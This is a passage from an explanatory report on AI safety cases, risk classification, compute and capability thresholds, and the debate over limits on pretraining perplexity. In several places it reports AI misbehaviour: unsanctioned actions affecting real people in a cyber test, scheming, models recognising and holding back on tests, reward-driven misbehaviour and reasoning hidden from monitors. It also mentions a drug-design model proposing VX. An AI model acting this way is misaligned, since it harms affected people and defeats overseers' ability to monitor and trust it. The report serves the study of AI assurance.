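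Littlewood and Strigini found that a good development process and a long test without failures together justify more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. They prefer to design the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be extremely reliable. They cite guidance for the British nuclear industry from the early 1990s, under which a safety analysis could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 trials without a failure can support a claim at that limit. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety equipment. A standard for AI could set a similar limit on the reliability developers may claim for a learned component, so that they could not base a safety argument on a number that nobody can check.

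Kalra and Paddock suggest pilot studies before widespread use, and the Bayesian calculation shows why small steps help. After a million clean conversations, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance that the next million will be clean at about 50%, and the chance that the next 10,000 will be clean at about 99%. A retailer can therefore extend the chatbot's use with little risk at each step, as long as each step is small compared with the record so far and the model and its customers stay much the same. This works for leaked addresses because the firm can survive the first leak and learn from it, but it is a poor way to find out whether a frontier model will help someone disable a water plant.

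## How is evidence turned into an argument that a system is safe?

When a system's first failure could do unacceptable harm, its developer has to argue in advance that the system is safe enough, and the evidence is always incomplete. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It sets out the developer's reasoning so that other people can challenge it. Without one, an assessor may receive 400 pages of test reports and have to guess why the developer thinks they are sufficient.

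### The parts of a safety case

The argument has a top-level claim, for example that the triage tool is safe enough for adults in a particular emergency department. The context makes the claim precise by specifying the version of the tool, the patients, what the nurses do and how safe is safe enough. The strategy is how the developer breaks the claim into sub-claims, perhaps one for each way the tool could harm a patient. The developer then gives evidence for each sub-claim.

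*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines an argument as the rule that connects the evidence to the claim. Developers tend to leave this rule out. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests on evidence with no reasoning to connect the two. A reader of such a case can see what the testers did but not why it should be enough to support the claim.

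Engineers often draw the safety case as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation, a common format, puts claims in rectangles, strategies in parallelograms and evidence in circles. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. An unsupported claim appears as a rectangle with nothing under it, which is much easier to spot than a gap in a long report.

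An assessor can question each step. They may find an urgent patient the tool ranked last, which is direct evidence against the claim. The test records may contain errors. The evidence may also be accurate but not support the claim, for instance if the developer tested the tool at a children's hospital. This last problem is the easiest to miss because the documents contain no errors.

### Reactors, oil platforms and the Nimrod

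Feakins and colleagues trace the formal safety case to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. The operator has to explain why its plant is safe, and an inspector decides whether the explanation is good enough, so the regulator doesn't try to write detailed rules for every plant. This approach makes sense when plants differ a lot and the operator understands its plant better than the regulator does. Both conditions hold for frontier AI.

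The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after explosions and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 made this a legal duty.

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified,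 and hadn't made this clear to its customer.

Haddon-Cave traced the failure largely to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. He concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. Instead, people who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as paperwork. Safety engineers call this "paper safety", and it is a real danger for AI developers, who usually believe in their products too.

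### A safety case for the triage tool

Suppose a hospital wants to use the triage tool as an aid to its nurses. A nurse sees every patient and can override the tool's ranking. The developer's top claim is that the tool is safe enough for adults in this emergency department, meaning that the tool and the nurses together miss no more than one urgent patient in 100 (an invented figure). To support this claim, the developer's strategy is to address wrong rankings, missing rankings and unnoticed changes to the tool.

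| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The tool flags at least 95% of urgent patients | It flagged 485 of 500 in the hospital's own records | Who decided which patients were urgent? |
| Nurses correct at least 80% of the tool's misses | They corrected 84 of 100 errors planted in simulated shifts | Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones |
| A patient without a ranking goes straight to a nurse | This happened in all 200 tests with cut connections and damaged records | Staff may act differently when the department is full |
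| The hospital runs the version the developer tested | The cryptographic hashes match, and the contract bans unannounced updates | A change in another hospital system could alter the tool's inputs |

The first two sub-claims together give the required limit. If the tool misses 5% of urgent patients and the nurses fail to correct 20% of those misses, 1% of urgent patients are still missed.

In response to the first doubt, the developer says that it counted patients as urgent if the nurses on duty had rated them urgent. So the test left out every emergency that the nurses had missed. The 485 correct results are genuine, but they no longer support the sub-claim, and the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the nurses' ratings.

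Doctors therefore check what happened to all the patients over the following 48 hours. They confirm that the original 500 were urgent and find 40 more urgent patients whom the nurses had rated non-urgent. The tool flagged only 22 of those 40. Its sensitivity is 507 out of 540, about 93.9%, so the first sub-claim is false.

The second sub-claim is also weakened. The tool missed 33 patients, 18 of whom the nurses had also overlooked. If the nurses correct none of those 18 errors and 80% of the other 15, then 21 urgent patients out of 540 are missed, nearly four times the limit. The 1% figure was based on the assumption that nurses are as good at catching the tool's errors on hard cases as on easy ones.

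The developer chooses a more cautious setting and tests it on 540 other urgent patients, whom doctors have identified by the same 48-hour check. The tool flags 526 of them, or 97.4%, with a lower confidence bound of about 95.7%. The new evidence restores the first sub-claim. But the nurses would have to catch at least nine of the 14 misses to stay within the limit, and the old simulation can't show that they would, because it used easier errors and a setting with fewer false alarms. The hospital should wait for a new simulation before it relies on the top claim.

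### Why AI strains the method

Lee and colleagues argue that classical safety cases, like functional safety, assume a system built to a specification. Classical safety cases also assume that engineers can list the hazards in advance, but developers discover many of an AI system's abilities only after training. There may also be no reliable record of the right answers, as with the nurses' ratings. The company that owns the product may not control the model inside it. The hospital's contract bans unannounced updates, but a retailer whose chatbot runs on another company's model may not have that protection.

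Their taxonomy is meant to help people write and compare cases under these conditions. Claims may be assertions, or they may concern the constraints on a system or the system's capabilities. Arguments may demonstrate a claim, make a comparison, explain a cause, weigh risks or appeal to norms. The seven families of evidence are empirical results, mechanistic evidence about how a model works, comparisons, expert judgement, formal methods, records from operation and evidence from models of the system. The categories can overlap, so a developer doesn't have to fit each item into just one.

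In the triage case, whether the tool passes may depend on the type of argument the developer uses. The nurses alone had flagged 500 of the 540 urgent patients, or 92.6%. At its first setting, the tool flagged 93.9%. It failed the 95% requirement, but the developer could argue by comparison that it was no worse than existing practice. Lee and colleagues expect such comparisons to be common in AI, often with practices that nobody has certified. A comparison can be a reasonable basis for a decision, but the developer should have to choose it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer can try one type of argument after another until the tool passes.

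### Three arguments for frontier models

Most proposed safety cases for frontier models use some mixture of three arguments. The simplest is that the model can't do the dangerous thing. This assumes, perhaps wrongly, that tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it. The argument no longer works for the best models when the danger is breaking into computer networks, since GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt on AISI's hardest cyber range. In other areas, the tests are becoming too easy. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can no longer show how far the model is from a dangerous level. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because models have saturated its best task-based tests.

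A developer whose model has a dangerous ability can argue that safeguards prevent harm, but it must then show that they work against determined people and are running wherever the model is. The second premise looks weaker today. Stolen weights run without the developer's filters, and Anthropic's eleven-month classifier gap shows that a safeguard can fail even on the developer's own servers. For a safety case, the gap going unnoticed is worse than the gap itself, because anyone reading the case in those months would have relied on a false premise.

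The last argument is that the model can be trusted not to attempt harm, even if nothing would stop it. This assumes that good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour elsewhere, which is hard to defend for a model that suspects it is in a test 96% of the time. There is also direct evidence of bad behaviour in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards, but a trust argument is supposed to hold without them.

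Training can reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals of its own. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. At a rate of 0.5%, a model would still scheme in 5,000 of every million tasks. Trust is probably the weakest of the three arguments now, but developers may need it most as models learn to get around safeguards.

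### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic has come closer than most developers to publishing a full safety case. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of the company's models contributing to catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but "not fully negligible". METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), partly because the models' abilities were limited.

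Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, a step up from "very low" in the previous report. The argument has eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
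4. The expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. They are somewhat likely to mitigate it if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive.
7. The company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

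The third claim has four sub-claims, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the actual training, and tests of the finished models. Anthropic rates two of them as showing that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two as showing that it is only "somewhat unlikely", yet its overall verdict is "very unlikely". Combining weak evidence in this way can be sound if the lines of evidence are independent. If each of the four cut the odds of misalignment to a third, together they would cut them to 1/81 of the original odds. But if the same blind spot affects all four, together they may be little stronger than one alone. Experience with earlier models, for instance, is reassuring only if the company could have detected misalignment in those models.

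Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed this argument for METR in October 2026. They could read the internal version of the report but had no other access, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but didn't change its conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

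A company can be right that its models are low-risk even if its argument for this is weak, but the weakness matters for the next model. If the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do serious harm, that reason gets weaker with every release. A company that attributes the low-risk rating to its safeguards and training may carry on as before even after its models become capable enough to be dangerous.

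The same thing had happened with the previous report. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's February argument that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The review found that the argument rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters in a survey that small, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating it completely. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of outside evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

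### Have frontier developers ignored the engineers?

Feakins and colleagues think that researchers on frontier models have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that many frontier proposals start the case only once the model is finished, then argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. In established industries, engineers start the case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Aircraft makers, for example, have to show how their design decisions made a crash unlikely, as well as that the aircraft didn't crash in testing. For a frontier model, the equivalent decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to use a more capable design whose reasoning is harder to read.

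The paper recommends listing hazards, reducing each one, and recording who accepts the remaining risk. This is sensible, but some engineering tools may not work well for AI. A risk assessment usually combines a harm's probability with its severity, and the paper points out that human extinction looks infinitely severe, however unlikely it is. Its authors think a principle from UK practice eases this problem: a company must reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But someone would still have to decide how much effort is disproportionate when the benefit is a lower chance of extinction. They also expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for frontier AI.

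The criticism applies less to Anthropic's report than to some others, because it covers monitoring during training, the use of models inside the company and a review before internal use, not only the moment of public release. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning the arguments in safety cases into fixed rules, because each safety case should suit its system. A standard can meet this objection by requiring every case to include a hazard list, stated assumptions and a record of doubts, without dictating the argument.

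### Can a developer argue fairly for its own product?

Someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson raised this problem in 2011 and recommended that engineers try to show that a system is unsafe. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases for frontier models have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development, and that Greenblatt's criticism applies to cases written at the end to justify a release.

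That reply is only partly convincing, because the developer still decides what to look for. Recording doubts helps more, because if the triage developer has to record the question of who judged the patients urgent, it can't quietly drop it, and an assessor can ask how it was resolved. Anthropic lists four limitations of its misalignment argument, including that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A weak developer could still fill such a list with harmless doubts, so someone outside the company has to be able to add to it.

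The prospect of outside scrutiny can lead a developer to find problems it had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found the January 2026 incident, which its first search had missed, while assembling material for METR. It then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. METR's request prompted the discovery, although Anthropic might have noticed the missing transcripts anyway.

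Independent review does not guarantee that a safety case is sound. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that it had supported the work without checking it properly. Another proposal is to have a second team write a "risk case", the strongest argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases. But Haddon-Cave had proposed the risk case as a replacement for the safety case, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against having a second team write one alongside it. Whoever challenges the safety case needs enough independence and access to do it properly.

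### Do safety cases improve outcomes?

There is little evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson complained that most papers on safety cases explained how to write one or gave the author's opinion, and that hardly anyone had evaluated whether they worked. British waters have had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, though such disasters were also rare before then. The government also moved offshore safety to a different regulator and required emergency valves on pipelines at about the same time as it introduced safety cases, so nobody can say how much safety cases contributed. The Nimrod crash shows that a bad safety case can fail to prevent an accident. Haddon-Cave judged that a good one would have prevented it, but that can't be tested.

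For frontier AI, the record is far too short to show whether safety cases have any effect on accidents. METR's reviews found faults in Anthropic's reasoning, such as the miscounted survey answer, that would have been harder to find if the company had published only its conclusion. Researchers could test this benefit by giving two groups of assessors the same evidence about a system with known faults, including a safety case for only one group, and counting how many faults each group finds.

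## How should risk levels be set, and what burden does each justify?

Hardly anyone disputes that the burden should be proportionate to the risk. A full safety case for a spam filter, for example, would cost more than any harm the filter is likely to do. But lawyers and safety engineers mean different things by "proportionate".

### Two meanings of proportionality

In EU law, a measure is proportionate if it is suitable for its purpose, necessary and not excessive. Suppose a government wants to stop shop chatbots from leaking customers' addresses and considers making every retailer pay for a yearly audit. The audit is unsuitable if the auditors only read policies, because that won't find a leak. It is unnecessary if a test of the access check would find the same leaks for a tenth of the price. It is excessive if nothing cheaper works but the audit costs far more than the leaks do.

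British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when a roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal interpreted this to mean that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This rule protects people from inadequate precautions, whereas the EU test mainly protects companies from excessive regulation. Suppose a precaution would cost the triage tool's developer $200,000 and prevent an expected $100,000 of harm. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but the British rule would probably require it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate.

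Britain's Health and Safety Executive sorts risks into three bands. It treats a yearly risk of death above about one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in almost any circumstances. It regards a risk below about one in a million as broadly acceptable. The rule of gross disproportion applies to risks in between.

In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann fits the Act's classes to these bands, with banned uses at the top, high-risk systems in the middle, and minimal-risk systems such as spam filters at the bottom. The match is approximate because the British bands measure risk in deaths per year, while the Act has no figure for how much bias or intrusion on privacy is acceptable. Its design requirement is also stricter than the British rule, since it requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" and doesn't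 mention cost.

### When does an assessment pay for itself?

A simple test is that an assessment is worth its cost if

p × d × L > C

where p is the chance that the system has a serious defect, d is the chance that the assessor finds it, L is the loss that fixing it would avoid, and C is the cost of the assessment. Suppose p is 2% and d is 50%. The assessment then has a 1% chance of preventing the loss, so a $300,000 audit breaks even at a loss of $30 million. These inputs are illustrative, as are those in the table.

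| System | Chance of a serious defect | Chance of finding it | Loss avoided | Most the assessment is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | 5% | 50% | $100,000 | $2,500 |
| Support chatbot | 5% | 60% | $2 million | $60,000 |
| Triage tool, all hospitals together | 2% | 60% | $50 million | $600,000 |
| Frontier model | 2% | 50% | $10 billion | $100 million |

The loss varies far more than the other inputs, so it largely determines how much scrutiny a system deserves. The triage figure assumes that the hospitals share one assessment, and a single small hospital couldn't justify spending $600,000.

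A buyer can use the same calculation to decide how deep an audit should go. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits of frontier developers. They recommend the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline, and the next as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that second level, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. The top two levels aren't feasible yet.

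Suppose, again for illustration, that an audit at the lowest level costs $300,000 and finds half of serious defects, while one at the next level costs $1 million and finds 80%. If p is still 2%, the deeper audit raises the chance of preventing the loss from 1% to 1.6%. The extra 0.6 percentage points cost $700,000, so they are worth paying for only if the loss would exceed about $117 million. Someone who compared the $1 million audit with no audit would get a break-even loss of $62.5 million, and might pay for the deeper audit when it isn't worth the extra money.

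Nobody knows p, the chance of a serious defect. If it could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%, the loss at which the $300,000 audit breaks even ranges from $600 million down to $12 million. It can help to fix the loss and solve for p instead. If the loss would be $1 billion, the audit is worth its cost as long as p is above 0.06%. A developer that thinks the audit is a waste of money then has to argue that its model's chance of a serious defect is below 0.06%, and very few have good enough evidence to do so.

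The formula also doesn't account for irreversible losses. A retailer can compensate customers and repair its chatbot, but nobody can recall stolen model weights or revive a patient who has died. The formula treats a 1% chance of losing $3 billion as equal to a certain loss of $30 million, although the first could destroy a company that would survive the second. In such cases, it is sensible to pay more than the break-even price, especially if a short delay would reveal more about the risk.

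The party that pays for the audit may also bear little of the harm. If a developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, its break-even point is $300 million instead of $30 million. For losses between those figures, the audit would benefit society but leave the developer worse off. This is probably the best economic argument for making some assessments compulsory. A rule of gross disproportion would require audits at even lower losses. If a regulator required precautions costing up to three times their expected benefit, the developer would have to buy the $300,000 audit once the loss exceeded $10 million.

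### What would it cost in Europe?

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated that a small firm with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had worked on the study behind the Commission's estimate, replied that this figure was mostly the one-off cost of setting up a quality-management system, which many companies already have. Their study had put that cost at €193,000 to €330,000.

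Both sides could be right about different firms. A medical device maker that already has a quality-management system might pay close to the Commission's figure, while a start-up that has to build one would pay far more. All these estimates are rough because they predate the final Act and the standards.

Fixed costs fall hardest on small firms. A €300,000 management system costs 3% of annual sales for a company with sales of €10 million, and 0.03% for one with sales of €1 billion. But a bad triage tool endangers patients just as much whoever made it, so a firm's size is a poor reason to ask for weaker evidence. Governments could instead make the evidence cheaper to produce, for example by paying for test data that every maker of triage tools can use.

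### Sorting by use

Nobody can do the break-even calculation properly for every product, so legislators sort systems into classes. The AI Act does this mainly by use. It bans some uses, such as social scoring by governments. A system is high-risk if it is covered by certain EU product-safety laws or has a use on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage. Most chatbots only have to tell people that they are machines. Teichmann counts this as a fourth class, "limited risk", but *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) leaves it out because some legal scholars don't consider it a separate level. The disclosure duty can apply on top of the high-risk requirements, as it does for a chatbot that screens job applicants.

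Gasiola and colleagues describe the classes as the result of two balancing decisions. Legislators weigh a system's possible harm against its purpose, then weigh the reduction in risk against the burden of regulation. That explains why the Act bans emotion recognition at work but allows it for medical or safety reasons. The software may be just as intrusive in both cases, but a medical or safety purpose justifies more intrusion.

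The Commission has never published a method for turning the probability and severity of harm into a level of risk, so a provider can choose one that makes its system look safer. For example, it could describe a triage tool's harm as one patient in 100,000 rather than as 150 people a year across 300 hospitals that each use the tool on 50,000 patients a year. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking". Providers have a reason to do it, because the Act lets them exempt a listed system from the high-risk class if they judge that it poses no significant risk. This exception makes sense for software that only turns a nurse's handwriting into typed text, but some providers will apply it too broadly.

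Honest providers may also struggle to classify their systems. In 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI, tried to classify 106 business systems using a draft of the Act. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% low-risk, but it couldn't clearly classify the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18% and 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The sample wasn't random, and later changes to the text may have settled some of the doubtful cases. Still, a company can't budget for compliance without knowing which risk class its product is in.

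Three hard cases show where sorting by use works and where it doesn't. One is a model with many uses. The same frontier model may write a birthday poem, screen job applicants and help someone look for flaws in a bank's software. No single use describes it, so the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

A harmless tool can also be put to a dangerous use. If a clinic buys the retailer's chatbot software and sets it to tell callers whether they need to come in, the product becomes high-risk under the Act and the clinic takes over the provider's duties. That is sensible, but it depends on somebody noticing the new use. This is less likely when a nurse pastes a patient's symptoms into an ordinary chatbot, because there is no new product and probably no paperwork.

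Small models with dangerous skills are the hardest to place in a risk level. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, reported that they had changed a model for designing medicines so that it sought toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and making them would have been much harder than designing them. But someone who looked only at the model's intended use would have seen a tool for finding medicines.

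### Severity, exposure and controllability

Carmakers have a finer scale that doesn't need a list of uses. Under ISO 26262, engineers give each possible failure three scores. Severity runs from 0 for no injuries to 3 for injuries likely to kill. Exposure, from 0 to 4, is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter. Controllability, from 0 to 3, is how hard the driver would find it to avoid harm. If none of the scores is 0, engineers can add them to find the level. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management.

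Suppose both headlights fail on a dark road. A crash could kill someone (3), drivers are in this situation fairly often (3), and most of them could still brake safely (2). The scores total 8, so the headlights get level B.

The sum leaves out the probability that the headlights will fail. The level determines how hard the engineers have to work to make failure rare, so they can start without knowing the failure rate, which is the most awkward input in the break-even formula.

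The scale also suits the triage tool fairly well. Severity scores 3 because a wrong ranking can kill, and exposure scores 4 because urgent patients arrive on every shift. Controllability depends on the nurses. A score of 2 means that at least 90% of drivers could avoid harm, but in the invented safety case the nurses corrected only 84 of 100 planted errors, so controllability scores 3 and the level is D. If a clearer screen helped nurses catch 95%, the level would fall to C, and if the hospital later took the nurse out of the process, it would return to D. The level would therefore change with how the hospital uses the tool, whereas the AI Act's "high-risk" label stays the same in all three situations.

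It works less well elsewhere. Severity covers only injuries, so an unfair rejection for a job would score 0. The top score is the same for one death as for a million. Exposure measures how often a situation arises by chance, but an attacker creates the situation on purpose, so the score would mean little for the medicine-design model. A frontier agent may take thousands of actions before anyone reads about the first, so controllability would nearly always be 3 unless the operator had a monitor that could block actions.

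### Sorting by computing power and revenue

For general-purpose models, legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computing used in training. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (a number the model learns) per token of text. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it takes more than 10^25 operations to train, although the developer can dispute this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

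A threshold based on training compute is easy to apply, and a developer knows before training starts whether a model will exceed it. It also works for models with many uses, because it doesn't depend on how a model is used. But it misses small models with dangerous capabilities.

The American threshold also misses many large models. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He also said that a threshold based on computing alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, points out that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining. The post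 calls this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A reply notes that the strongest Claude models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

The threshold has become outdated because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run. Since June, Anthropic has urged legislators to lower the American threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently. The lower threshold would cover more of today's models, but it would also become outdated. If efficiency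 tripled every year, developers would make up the tenfold difference in about two years.

Revenue is an even weaker indicator of danger, since it measures what a company can afford. Low revenue is a fair reason to spare a small developer some paperwork. But a new company with billions of dollars from investors and no product on sale yet could train a very capable model and stay below $500 million in revenue.

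### Sorting by measured capability

A more direct approach is to test what the model can do. Several developers have set thresholds for their own models this way. OpenAI's 2025 framework rates a capability "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. Capability thresholds don't become outdated as computing thresholds do, because a model that can break into a hardened network is dangerous whether it took 10^24 or 10^27 operations to train.

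Capability testing can also catch a small model that is dangerous, provided that someone tests it. Public libraries host more than a million models, and nobody is going to test them all for the ability to help with nerve agents. The results also come late, because a model can't be tested until it exists. And when developers write their own thresholds, they decide what counts as crossing one. METR, for example, thought that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed one of the company's thresholds.

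A threshold can also be relative. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. This definition keeps the number of audited developers manageable and doesn't need updating. But a model drops out of the class when its rivals improve, even though it can do as much harm as before.

### Can one number measure capability?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued publicly about perplexity, a measure that would be available earlier than capability tests and be more informative than computing power. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use it to compare their models.

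In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token. To measure how well it has learned, testers show it new text and record the probability it gives to each correct next token. The loss is the average of −ln(probability), so a better model has a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its loss would be about 0.69 and its perplexity 2.

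Pachocki's case rests on the view that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction. 机器之心 adds that the loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Measured on OpenAI's own code, GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November had reached 0.732. If the two scales are the same, another drop of that size would bring OpenAI to about 0.70, the top of that range.

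He proposed "common limits" on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would not cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also called on developers to agree on limits, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own losses and called the measure an excellent research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that the measure leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The table compares four OpenAI models by loss and by Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

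| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave similarly, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they do, especially if a cap made developers put all their effort into the later stages.

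Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer can easily make its loss look worse. Customers never see the loss, so a company could change the last part of pretraining, or train partly on some other objective, without harming the product. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model could remain very capable without the letter Z, but if it gave every Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would spot that at once, but subtler versions might pass. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a capability index is harder to cheat, because a developer that wants a low score has to make a worse product or lie about it. That seems a little optimistic, because a developer can also get a low score by testing its model badly, and a model that recognises the test may hold back.

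His third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave to earn it. As evidence, Anthropic published misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four models that went through the later training together. The score fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, and it should carry little weight, because there are only four models and Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be in a test, which could explain its good behaviour.

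OpenAI has the opposite worry, that models with better pretraining can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan accepts this is happening but thinks better models will also make better monitors. Neither company has shown which danger is greater.

Comparing models from different companies is a practical problem that looks easier to solve. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a paragraph equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 120, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.75. Testers could divide the total loss by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test texts.

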